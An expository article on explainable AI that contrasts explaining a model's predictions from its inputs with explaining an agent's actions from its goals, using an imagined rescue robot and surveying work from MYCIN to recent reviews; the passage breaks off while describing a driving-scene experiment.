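# Data-driven and goal-driven explainable AI: explaining predictions from inputs and actions from goals

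## What is the difference between explaining a prediction and explaining an action?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to help people understand the outputs and actions of AI systems. It has two branches, one for systems that take in data and return an answer, such as a diagnosis from a scan, and one for systems that act over time to reach a goal, such as delivery robots.

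*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) defines both branches of explainable AI (XAI). Data-driven XAI explains how the input data led to a machine-learning system's decision. Goal-driven XAI, or explainable agency, builds robots and other agents that can explain their behaviour to lay users, so that users can accurately understand what the agent is trying to achieve and what it can and cannot do. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) still uses both terms and remarks that most research has gone into explaining machine learning, with much less on agents.

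Suppose a rescue team sends a small robot along a fixed search route after a landslide. Its ordinary camera and heat camera pick up a warm, reddish shape some way off the route, half under branches. The robot's image software labels the shape "person", with a score of 0.8 out of 1, and the robot leaves its route and drives there. A rescuer at the control screen wants to know why the software labeled the shape a person, which is a prediction, and why the robot drove to it, which is an action.

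We can explain why the robot saw a person by citing its pixels and heat readings, which showed one red patch and another that was warmer than the ground. Explaining why it drove there requires citing its goal of reaching injured people and its belief that one was lying at that spot.

In real searches, the prediction and the action often come from different parties. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* describes a mountain search in which software picked out some oddly coloured pixels in drone images. Rescuers then flew a drone to the place to check whether the pixels were the man's helmet. The software made the prediction, but the rescuers chose the action and could give their own reasons for it. The invented robot does both jobs, so it needs to explain both its prediction and its action.

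### From pixels to a label

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from examples. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes supervised learning, the kind of training that suits the robot's camera. People collect examples with the right answers, here pictures marked "person" or "no person". A cost function measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that difference. After training, the model takes a new picture and returns a label. Researchers call this label a prediction even when, as here, it concerns the present.

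An input feature is one piece of the model's input. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) gives pixels and words as typical features. For the robot, a feature might be the colour of one pixel or the temperature at one spot.

*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025), for example, describes a person detector for places such as disaster sites that works by finding clothing. A small neural network takes the brightness of each pixel in four wavelength bands and decides whether the pixel shows clothing. The program then joins clothing pixels into regions and draws a box round each region, which counts as a detected person. Ono used clothing because detectors that go by shape learn mostly from pictures of people standing up, so they do badly on someone lying crumpled on the ground. In a simulated rescue scene, the clothing method reached an average precision (a standard score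 that rewards finding the targets and penalises false alarms) of 93.5%, against 53.8% for the best shape-based detector in the comparison.

Even this small network, with two inner layers of 16 and 8 units and 49 outputs, has nearly six hundred weights, and most image-recognition networks are far larger. None of the weights is labelled with a meaning such as "sleeve", so a person could print them all out and still not know why the network classified a particular pixel as clothing. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can inspect its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

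### From a label to a detour

A predicted label does not cause an action by itself. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time to reach goals, and the label is only one piece of the information it uses. The best-known design for agents whose reasons people can read is the BDI agent, which programmers give explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

A belief, in this sense, is an entry in the agent's store of information, such as "person at grid square 14". An agent can have beliefs without being conscious, and its beliefs can be false. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes beliefs as "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" information. A goal is a state that the agent works to bring about. A plan is a sequence of actions that can achieve a goal, and in most BDI systems programmers write the plans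 in advance.

Agiollo and Omicini describe the cycle that connects these parts. In the robot, the image software outputs the label "person". A revision step checks the label against what is already in the store and adds the belief that a person is at square 14. The agent then generates the options that its beliefs and goals now allow, which are finishing the route or going to the person. From these it selects the ones it will pursue, which are its intentions. It chooses to go to the person and runs the matching plan (leave the route, drive to square 14, send a picture), which starts the motors.

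A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. The BDI robot's policy consists of its plans and the steps that choose among them, and a programmer can read it. Other robots learn their whole policy in training. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) mentions policies that map observations and instructions in ordinary language directly to robot controls. A robot with such a policy may have no stored belief about square 14 to look up, whereas the rescue robot has one, which makes its actions easier to explain.

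The rescuer's question about the detour can now get several true answers, none of which refers to pixels. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opens a window. Both his belief that someone was outside and his desire to see who it was explain the action. Likewise, the robot drove off because it believed a person was lying there, or because its goal is to reach injured people. Winikoff adds the valuing, a preference among available options. The robot could have finished its route, but reaching a person ranked higher. This preference matters to a rescuer who wants to know why the robot went there instead of carrying on.

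Anjomshoae and colleagues point out that users tend to attribute mental states to robots, and that a user who receives no explanation makes one up, which may not match what happened inside the robot. For example, a rescuer might decide that the robot had lost its signal and steer it back to the route by hand.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the control screen explains the label as "person: head and two arms visible". The rescuer sees something like arms in the picture and is satisfied, but the model in fact responded to warm fabric, not arms. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) would call this explanation plausible, because it convinces people, but not faithful, because it does not reflect the process by which the model reached its output. A printout of every weight and every multiplication would be perfectly faithful but not plausible,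 because it would convince nobody at the control screen.

Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will offend again, along with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's real reasoning. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same worry about deceived users. Under the definition of plausibility in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be convincing whether or not the prediction is correct.

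Jacovi and Goldberg reject two ways of testing whether an explanation is faithful, which are asking people whether it is good and measuring whether people work better with it. People who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. To show the problem with measuring performance, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

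One alternative is erasure. If an explanation ranks certain pixels as the most important, a tester blanks them out and runs the model again. If the robot's model still returns "person" at about 0.8 with the supposed arms covered, that is evidence against the message about arms. A weakness of the test is that it assumes each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They also doubt that any explanation will ever be completely faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose something, and they would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because the available tests are all proxies with different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task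 or model to another.

The way an explanation is produced affects how far to trust it. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model decides, from ante-hoc ones, which come from the same computation as the decision. A common post-hoc method builds a second, simpler model of how feature values relate to predictions and presents the relationships in that model as the explanation. Agents' actions can also be explained in either way. When a robot turns, it can record the goal and belief that triggered its plan and report them later. Alternatively, a separate program can examine the robot's movements afterwards and suggest a likely reason for them, without necessarily tracing the reasoning that led to them.

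A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, but it needs checking, as does an explanation that supposedly comes from the decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on this and cite attention mechanisms, parts of a neural network that assign weights to pieces of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on them.

### When the person is a heap of clothes

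The robot reaches square 14 and finds a pile of clothes, warm from the sun. Its log contains the goal of reaching injured people, the belief that one was at square 14, and the preference for going there over finishing the route. The log accurately explains why the robot drove there, and the decision was reasonable given the belief. But the log doesn't help the rescuer find the mistake, because the false belief is one of its premises. The rescuer has to ask for an explanation of the prediction to learn that the label was based on red fabric and a warm surface. The team then knows to double-check anything that could be loose clothing, and the developers know which pictures to add to the training set.

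Mistakes like this are easy to find. Ono's detector identifies people by their clothing, so an empty jacket should trigger it much as a worn one does. It also assigns a confidence of 1.0 to every box it draws, so an agent relying on it would have no uncertainty to report. Thermal detection can fail too. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) lists hot rocks, hot patches of ground and tree branches among the things that a detection program mistook for humans. Azran and colleagues describe a household robot that has to put a book on a shelf. A radio stands behind its gripper, and the vision model wrongly classifies the robot as holding the book. The robot then follows a plan that would be sensible if this were true, and sets off for the shelf with nothing in its hand.

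The rescuer may well stop at the goal explanation, because people like this kind of explanation. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people most preferred explanations by purpose for autonomous driving.

Part of the trouble is that the robot turned a score of 0.8 into a flat statement. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be unreliable or overconfident, and that converting their outputs into beliefs is not a trivial step. Azran and colleagues keep the belief as a probability instead. Their system asks the vision model whether a fact holds and compares the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false":

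p = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

It then combines p with the existing belief by multiplying their odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). If the model's most likely answer is that it cannot tell, p is set to 0.5, so its odds are 1 and the belief does not change.

The rescue robot starts with no opinion, a belief of 0.5. One picture scored at 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 and raises the belief to 0.8. A second picture of the same heap, also scored at 0.8, raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the belief to about 0.94. The update counts the second picture as fresh evidence, though it may only repeat a mistake from the first. Reporting "94% sure" shows the robot's uncertainty, which reporting "person" does not, but the rescuer still has to go back to the pixels to learn why.

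The data-driven explanation, in turn, cannot account for the detour, since a robot tasked with mapping the landslide could receive the same label and continue along its route. It can also miss a fault in the plan. Suppose the shape is a person, but a member of the rescue team sitting down to rest. The pixels and heat readings support the label, so someone who checks only the prediction will find nothing wrong. The plan is at fault because it applies to any person, when its designers meant a person in need of help. The rescuer discovers this only by asking why the robot drove there.

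## Where did the division come from, and do its two pairs of names mean the same thing?

Researchers have two pairs of names for the branches of explainable AI: data-driven and goal-driven, and perceptual and cognitive. A perceptual explanation describes how a system got from its sensor readings or other input to a label or an estimate. A cognitive explanation accounts for an action in terms of beliefs, goals, plans or similar states. The papers that set out these names appeared in 2018 and 2019. The two pairs are not synonyms, though they are easy to mistake for them. Programs that explain themselves are decades older than either pair, and the early ones did not separate the two kinds of explanation.

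### From a medical program to simulated soldiers

MYCIN was a 1970s expert system, a program that reasoned with rules people had written down. It helped doctors choose antibiotics for patients with meningitis or bacteria in the blood. A doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion, and it would show the rules that led there. When MYCIN requested information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that used the answer. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of reasoning, and the doctor could repeat this until reaching the goal at the top.

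Users could ask MYCIN how it reached a conclusion, which is a question about a prediction, or why it requested a test result, which is a question about an action. MYCIN answered both from the same readable rules, so nobody needed a separate branch of research for each. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the practical motive for the work, which is that experts and people seeking advice are both more likely to accept a program that can explain what it does.

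Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, writes that explanations that show people the rules tend to fail because they contain too much detail about the program and too little about the subject or the reasons for the design. His alternative, a system named Debrief, worked with a simulated fighter pilot. In his example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. Afterwards, a user picks an event from the mission summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and asks for the reason.

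To answer, Debrief retrieves the situation in which the pilot program made the decision and reruns the decision without the flight simulator, removing features of the situation one at a time. If the program now chooses something else, the missing feature mattered and belongs in the explanation. The weapons decision took seven reruns, two to show that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to find which facts about it were. Debrief saves the results as new rules, so a similar decision on a later mission needs fewer reruns. It can also identify an action that the program would have taken in slightly different circumstances, which in this case was flying closer to the other aircraft.

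The procedure resembles the erasure test for image models, except that it removes facts from the pilot's memory instead of pixels. Debrief used it to explain both the pilot's actions and the beliefs behind them. When a user asked why the pilot thought the rules of engagement allowed it to fire, Debrief answered that the other aircraft was known to be hostile, that the identification was electronic, and that the surveillance plane had confirmed it.

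Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) applied the name "Explainable AI" to the soldiers in Full Spectrum Command, a game that trains US Army officers to command a company of about 120 soldiers. The officer gives orders to platoons, and the program breaks each order into smaller tasks. "Clear building" becomes securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, and the assault is divided by floor and then by room. With so many steps, players can lose sight of how their orders affect what the soldiers do, and may blame the software when their own plan fails. So after the mission, a player can click on a soldier and choose from a fixed menu of questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition.

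None of the questions on that menu begins with "why". Van Lent and colleagues admit that the system could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?", because its task knowledge contained the order of the steps but not the reasons for it. They also removed the explanations for squads and smaller teams, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. This reason is awkward, since explanations are partly meant to reveal such behaviour.

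### Langley's explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, identify Debrief and the Army game as the closest earlier work. They object that both systems acted on knowledge supplied in advance and did not explain plans the agents had made themselves. They also credit both with answering what-if questions, although van Lent and colleagues state that their Army game, unlike Debrief, runs no what-if simulations.

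Explainable agency is their name for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. The agent they have in mind receives instructions, works for a long time with little or no human contact, and answers questions at a debriefing. They ask that it be able to:

- explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected of each, and why it preferred one;
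- report which actions it carried out, in as much detail as the listener wants, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans;
- explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and on request suggest what would have been better in hindsight or what it would have done in other situations;
- put all of this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

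The rescue robot that drove to a heap of clothes would meet only some of these demands. Its log holds a goal, a belief and a preference, which are enough to explain the detour. Langley and colleagues would also require a record of what it expected to find if it finished the route, and of what it did when it discovered its mistake. They therefore want agents to have an episodic memory of the situations, options and reasons that came up during the task. The agent must also represent its choices in terms that people understand and find the relevant memories when someone asks a question.

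In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four demands, though they thought most of the necessary technology existed. They proposed judging future systems by people's ratings of the answers, how much people trust the agent, and whether people who have talked to it can predict what it will do next.

Their paper mainly contrasts explaining a single decision with explaining a long stretch of activity. Their example of the easier task is a recommender system, which can explain each suggestion as it makes it. An agent that has been on a mission has to explain a series of connected choices, some of which only make sense in light of earlier ones. This distinction differs from the one between data and goals, because a single decision can serve a goal and a long mission can depend on a lot of data.

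Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, adds a restriction on what counts as an explanation. If nobody can interpret how an agent makes its decisions, a plausible story that a separate program produces afterwards does not qualify. An explanation must give genuine insight into the agent's reasons, so agents have to make decisions transparently, and "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". On this view, a robot that has learned all its behaviour as one large network does not have explainable agency, even if it talks fluently about its goals.

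Langley also widens the range of reasons an agent should be able to give. In his example, a driver speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. When later asked why, the driver says that saving a life mattered more than traffic law or politeness. The explanation consists almost entirely of social norms, some obeyed and some knowingly broken. Langley hypothesizes that if norms can be stored in much the same form as goals, an agent that can explain its actions and follow norms could justify itself in this way without any additional mechanism. He leaves this to be tested in experiments.

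### Two levels inside one agent

The names "perceptual" and "cognitive" come from PeCoX (perceptual-cognitive explanation), a 2018 framework for teams of people and agents. Its designers thought that most explainable AI projects dealt with one well-defined topic, such as interpreting a model or measuring trust, but that an agent on a team has to explain both what it has detected and what it is doing about it.

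One tool at the perceptual level is a confidence measure, which uses the model's record on similar cases to estimate how likely a particular output is to be right. The other chooses a foil, the alternative stated or implied in a contrastive question. If a rescuer asks "why a person?" and means "why a person and not a warm rock?", the rock is the foil. People often leave the foil unsaid, so PeCoX is meant to learn from their feedback which foil fits which situation.

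The cognitive level selects the beliefs, goals and emotions that go into an explanation of an action, because an agent can have so many beliefs and goals that listing them all would overwhelm the listener. In one example from the framework, an agent that advises someone to eat vegetables every day explains that it hopes the person will take the advice, wants the person to live healthily, and thinks the person eats too few vegetables. The emotions are quantities that the agent's program computes, and they can help with the selection. If one goal contributed most to making an event count as good or bad, that goal is a sensible one to mention.

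The levels are connected because the perceptual level supplies material for the agent's beliefs. In the rescue robot, the perceptual level would deal with the label "person" and its score of 0.8, and the cognitive level would deal with the decision to leave the route.

PeCoX also divides explanation into three phases, which apply at both levels. Generation produces the content, communication determines what to pass on and in what form, and reception concerns how well the person understands it. Separating the phases helps in the framework's diabetes project, where an assistant for children aged 8 to 14 predicts that a child will not complete the day's self-care tasks. The child, a parent and a health professional all need an explanation of this prediction. The reasons can be the same for all three, but the wording and detail should differ.

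The example also shows how broadly PeCoX uses "perceptual", since predicting that a child will skip a task doesn't involve seeing or hearing. The designers meant the perceptual tools to work with any machine-learning model, whatever its input, so in practice the perceptual level largely matches data-driven XAI.

### Two areas of research

Anjomshoae and colleagues used the names differently in 2019, to define the literature they were reviewing. They asked when and where the research on explainable agents was done, what the agents were for, how they were designed, and why people wanted explanations from them. They also asked whether the explanations drew on psychology or social science, whether they adapted to the situation and the user, how agents presented them, how researchers evaluated them, and what problems remained. A keyword search of four databases and search engines found 303 papers,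 of which they kept 62.

Their routine inclusion rules required a paper to date from 2008 or later, be relevant to explainable AI, make its own contribution rather than survey others, be accessible, and not duplicate a fuller version. Two other rules defined the boundary of the field.

The rule on subject matter included studies of explainability in goal-driven robots and agents, which the review equates with "cognitive explainability", and excluded studies that interpret machine-learning models. It still allowed goal-driven agents that use machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, to update what they know about the user or the surroundings. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The rule on communication required the agent to explain itself deliberately, whether in words, on a screen or with coloured lights. This excluded robots designed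 to behave predictably enough to need no explanation.

The field was young and growing quickly, and 30 of the 62 papers appeared in 2017 and 2018. The most common settings were robots working alongside people (29%) and robot navigation (20%), followed by search and rescue (10%). Text was the most common form of explanation, at 47%, while speech accounted for 3%. Thirty-nine papers did not base their explanations on any theory from psychology or the social sciences. No evaluation appeared in 32% of the papers, and 59% reported a study with users, often in fairly simple scenarios. The reviewers judged the presentation of results to be good in 12 papers and poor in 27.

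The figures for design are the most relevant to what "goal-driven" means. Only 9 of the 62 papers used the BDI architecture. Another 22 did not state how they generated explanations, 18 used their own method, and 3 used neural networks. Some of the custom methods may well have relied on explicit goals. But the reviewers did not require an agent to have a readable goal in its program, and most of the papers named no architecture that would guarantee one.

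### Deliberative, reactive and hybrid agents

In a 2023 review in *ACM Computing Surveys*, Sado and colleagues sort goal-driven agents by how they choose their actions. A deliberative agent has an internal model of the world and a planner, and it predicts what an action will lead to before taking it. BDI is the most common design of this kind. A reactive agent has no model of the world and responds to each stimulus as it comes. This category includes agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learn what to do in each situation without learning to predict what will happen next. A hybrid agent combines the two. For example, one robot in the review explores an area reactively, marking waypoints, and then uses them to plan later journeys.

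The rescue robot deliberates when it weighs the route against the possible casualty. If it also had a reflex that stopped the wheels in front of a rock without using a plan, it would be a hybrid. A robot that had learned to turn camera images directly into motor commands would usually count as reactive.

This matters for explanation because a deliberative agent can compare what it expected with what happened, or cite the goal that an action served. Sado and colleagues find that deliberative agents typically explain themselves when an expectation fails, when something unusual happens, when an action is likely to surprise someone, or when a user asks. However, programmers usually have to write the explanatory knowledge by hand or store long logs of the agent's internal states, and most explanation methods for these agents work in only one kind of setting.

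Some of these explanations are for the agent's own use. When ARTUE, a planning agent in the review, observes something that differs from its prediction, it infers a hidden cause and sets a new goal in response. This explanation concerns the world more than the agent's reasons for acting, but it could still help a person understand why the agent's goal changed.

The review also classifies methods as transparent or post hoc, and as specific to one domain or usable in many. Sado and colleagues had combined these two distinctions in their preprint of November 2021, which classified techniques as domain-specific, domain-agnostic or post hoc. The published version separates them, but some placements are still debatable. It lists Debrief as transparent and domain-specific, but Debrief builds its explanations after the event, by experiment, and Johnson wrote it to be independent of any domain so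 that other systems could use it. A new system would only have to supply a description of its working memory and a list of the decisions to be explained.

### How the names come apart

Sado and colleagues examine explanations of both perception and cognition for all three kinds of agent. They associate perception mainly with reactive behaviour and cognition with deliberation. For them, explaining a goal-driven agent includes describing what its sensors detected, whereas the 2019 review excludes the interpretation of machine-learning models. The table applies the three schemes to the rescue robot and to a robot whose whole policy is learned.

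| Scheme | What the names sort | Explaining the label "person" | A robot with a wholly learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeCoX | Levels of explanation within one agent | Perceptual | No obvious place, since the cognitive tools need stored beliefs and goals |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | Areas of research | Data-driven, so outside the review | Unclear, since the rule mentions only learning that updates an agent's knowledge |
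| Sado and colleagues | Kinds of agent, each with perception and cognition | Part of explaining a goal-driven agent | Goal-driven and usually reactive |

The 2019 review equates "goal-driven" with "cognitive" and cites PeCoX in support, but in PeCoX cognitive explanation covers only one level of an agent, whose perception also needs explaining. A goal-driven robot with a camera therefore needs both kinds of explanation, and calling the whole robot "cognitive" leaves out the perceptual level, where it mistook clothes for a person.

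The meaning of "explainable agency" has shifted too. Anjomshoae and colleagues use it interchangeably with "goal-driven XAI", but the two terms do not always cover the same agents. Langley denies that an agent with an opaque learned policy can have explainable agency, while Sado and colleagues count such agents as goal-driven and review methods for explaining them.

Recommender systems are also hard to classify. They make up 5% of the applications in the 2019 review, with films and music as examples, although Langley and colleagues had used them to illustrate the task that explainable agency goes beyond. Sado and colleagues also include recommenders, as well as systems for medical diagnosis. Their rule covers robots, agents or AI systems that "fulfil a specific function", whether or not a paper uses the term "goal-driven". A program that labels scans has a specific function, so the rule,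 read literally, would include the standard example of data-driven XAI.

It is safer to use "data-driven" and "goal-driven" for areas of research, and "perceptual" and "cognitive" for explanations. The rescue robot then belongs to goal-driven research and gives both perceptual and cognitive explanations.

### Systems or research communities?

The division may only reflect who works with whom. Anjomshoae and colleagues acknowledge that explainable AI draws people from machine learning, robotics, multi-agent systems and cognitive science who share no definitions. They chose their search terms from their own backgrounds in multi-agent systems, explainable AI and robotics, and most of the terms contain the word "agent" or "robot". Such a search had a good chance of finding work on explaining a trained network if the network was described as an agent, but not if a very similar network was described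 as a classifier. This would account for the film recommenders, and for the small number of papers built on BDI.

The history also supports this reading. MYCIN used one set of rules to explain both its conclusions and its requests, and Debrief used one experimental procedure for both actions and beliefs. Neither program had a part that clearly belonged to one branch. Once researchers began to build systems that used trained networks for perception and readable programs for planning, different groups specialized in different parts, and each wrote about the part it knew.

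The division is still worth keeping, and Langley's argument is the best reason. If an agent chose an action because of a goal, there should be a record of the goal and the options the agent rejected, which the explanation can report. Without such a record, an explanation in terms of goals is a guess, even if it sounds right. Merging the branches would make it easier to pass off that guess as a report. The heap of clothes example also showed that pixel scores and a log of goals help answer different questions.

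But this argument separates kinds of explanation and gives no reason to assign whole systems to one branch or the other. It is also stricter than the field's practice, since Langley would exclude learned agents that both reviews were willing to consider. As more agents learn their behaviour, a branch that followed his rule would have less and less to study. The division is therefore sound for sorting questions and the evidence needed to answer them, but much weaker as a way to sort systems.

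The terms are still in use despite these difficulties. In May 2026 Winikoff presented his work on BDI agents at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, the conference series where the 2019 review had appeared. Like that review, he treats "goal-driven XAI" and "explainable agency" as two names for one body of work. His method stays on the cognitive side, explaining an action by the beliefs behind it without tracing how the agent formed them. Winikoff also repeats the complaint about neglect, which has become milder. Sado and colleagues described studies of goal-driven agents as "still missing" in their 2021 preprint and "sparse" in the 2023 version.

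## What do people ask about a prediction, and what do they ask about an action?

If the division is mainly useful for sorting questions, it matters which questions people ask. Researchers have compiled lists of these questions for both predictions and actions.

### Questions about a prediction

Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected questions from the public about context-aware applications, programs that respond to circumstances such as the user's location. They sorted the questions into "intelligibility types". People wanted to know what information a program used, what it could produce, how it worked, why it did one thing and not another, what it would do in other circumstances, how certain it was, and how to control it.

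Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, adapted these types to machine learning. They also went through the existing explanation methods and worked out which questions each could answer. Their XAI Question Bank has nine categories, which come down to these questions:

- How does the model work overall?
- Why did this case get this prediction?
- Why didn't it get a different one?
- What would the model predict if the case changed in a particular way?
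- What would have to change for the case to get a different prediction?
- How much could the case change and still get the same prediction?
- What data did the model learn from?
- What does the output cover, and how should I use it?
- How well does the model perform?

They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what users of its AI products wanted to understand. The why and why-not questions often ranked near the top and came up for every product. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked last, which surprised the researchers. The designers doubted that an accuracy figure means much to a layperson, and one pointed out that in ordinary conversation people don't say how confident they are. Users wanted to know whether a system was good enough for a particular job. A rescuer, for example, can't decide from a score of 0.8 for "person" whether to send someone up an unstable slope.

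Only three user questions in the interviews were about what would have changed a prediction. Few commercial products offered that kind of explanation at the time, and people may not think to ask for it until they have seen it. One designer, who worked on an inventory tool, had seen LIME, a method that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. LIME could show that an item wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

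The question bank is biased towards questions that algorithms could already answer, because the researchers started from those. They checked it against 170 user questions from the interviews, and 124 fitted its categories. They set aside 22 of the rest as specific to one product and used the other 24 to extend the bank, for example with questions about how a system will change over time. But the user questions came from designers speaking on behalf of users, and the designers all worked for one company. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports interviews with end users themselves, who frequently asked who had developed the tool.

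People also compare cases. The full question bank includes questions about why two cases got the same prediction and why two cases got different ones. For example, someone whose application was rejected may want to know why a friend's similar one was accepted. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, used a shortened version of the bank because the full one would have taken participants too long to read.

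Some questions about a prediction also ask what to do. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know from a system that predicts a patient's risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay, and collected 54 questions. One participant asked why a patient was at risk and then whether she could adjust the patient's care. The paper classes her second question with those about what would change the prediction, but she wanted to know what to do for the patient. An explanation of the prediction only covers what the model would output, and a change that lowers the model's score need not make the patient healthier. If a model had learned that frequent clinic visits go with high risk, cancelling the visits would lower the score and might harm the patient.

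### Questions about an action

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions for a planner, a program that makes plans. Lightly reworded, they are:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
3. Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan at this point?
6. Why do I not need to replan at this point?

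Fox and colleagues proposed their list themselves rather than collecting it from the public, as Lim and Dey did, so it is weaker evidence of what people ask. But it sets out clearly what a good answer would have to contain.

A good answer to "Why did you do that?" names the later action that this one made possible. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is a poor answer, since it is true of nearly every action in a sensible plan. In one example, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The reason only becomes clear in the evening, when demand peaks and the network is too heavily loaded to be rearranged. In a short plan, people can usually see such links for themselves, so someone who asks the same question is more likely to mean "I would have done something else".

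Which of two plans is better depends on the standard used to compare them. One plan may take longer but cost less, and the planner may have minimised time while the person asking cares about cost. Fox and colleagues would normally accept an answer showing that the planner's choice is no worse than the alternative.

"Why can't you do that?" can be easy or very hard to answer. If the rescue robot can't enter a gully because the slope exceeds its tilt limit, it only has to report the limit and the slope. The question is harder when the robot could take the action but couldn't reach the goal afterwards, or when no plan would work at all. A program can sometimes prove this by searching through all the possibilities, but turning that search into a short argument that a person can follow is extremely difficult.

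The two questions about replanning arise while a plan is under way. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that falls behind schedule because of an unexpected current. If the delay will make a later step impossible, the operator needs to know which step and why. If the plan has enough spare time, the operator may still wonder why the vehicle is continuing with it unchanged. The question bank has no equivalent questions, because a classifier has no plan that could fail after it labels a picture.

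### Reasons and causes

People can use "why" to ask for a cause or a purpose. A pen, for example, has ink because someone filled it, and also because it needs ink to write. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* borrows this example from Tim Miller, a computer scientist who published a 2019 review of social science research on explanation.

Explanations of predictions cite whatever in the input led to the output. A pixel, for example, can only have influenced an image classifier's label if it was in the picture. The classifier has no purpose of its own in calling a shape a person, although its developers had purposes in building it. Explanations of actions usually cite a goal, which is a state that does not exist yet. They can also cite a false belief, such as the robot's belief about square 14, which explains its detour.

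Knowing an agent's goal also helps people predict what it will do when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will find another way if the usual road is closed. A rescuer who knows the robot's goal can likewise expect it to go round a fallen tree. Knowing which pixels mattered would help the rescuer predict the label on the next picture, but not the robot's route.

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people explain each other's intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. If a rescuer slips, a cause such as wet mud is enough. If she takes the ridge path, people look for her reasons, the considerations on which she decided. These may be beliefs (the valley is flooded), desires (she wants to reach the hut by dark) or valuings (she prefers a long walk to a wet one). The flood can be her reason only if she believes the valley is flooded, whereas wet mud can make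 her slip even if she doesn't know about it.

Malle also notes that people sometimes explain where the reasons came from. They might say that the rescuer distrusts valleys because she grew up beside a river that flooded, without implying that she thought about her childhood when she chose the path. Perceptual explanations can help explain an action in the same way. The robot's reason for leaving its route was a false belief, and the red fabric explains how it acquired that belief.

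We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance" when we predict and explain a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. We could instead predict the behaviour from the system's physical make-up or from what its designers built it to do. But it is far easier to predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to keep its queen than by tracing the current through its circuits. People can take this stance without deciding what, if anything, goes on in the machine's mind.

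### Do people expect reasons from robots?

In 2017 Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that people will explain the behaviour of a robot that chooses its own actions the same way they explain a person's, and will expect the robot to explain itself that way too. Their argument is that people explain intentional behaviour by reasons, and tend to see such a robot as behaving intentionally. Experiments can test whether people do this.

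Gyevnar and colleagues, who wrote *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, did so with 14 short animated driving scenes. In one, a blue car turns right and stops for pedestrians. They showed 54 people seven scenes each, told them where the car was heading, and asked four things about each scene:

- what the car did;
- why it took these actions over others to reach its goal;
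- how the scene influenced it;
- what changes to the scene would have made it act differently.

Half of the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the rest read only that it was a car. Another 382 people then rated the answers, except the plain descriptions, on how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. Each person rated 13 answers about one scene.

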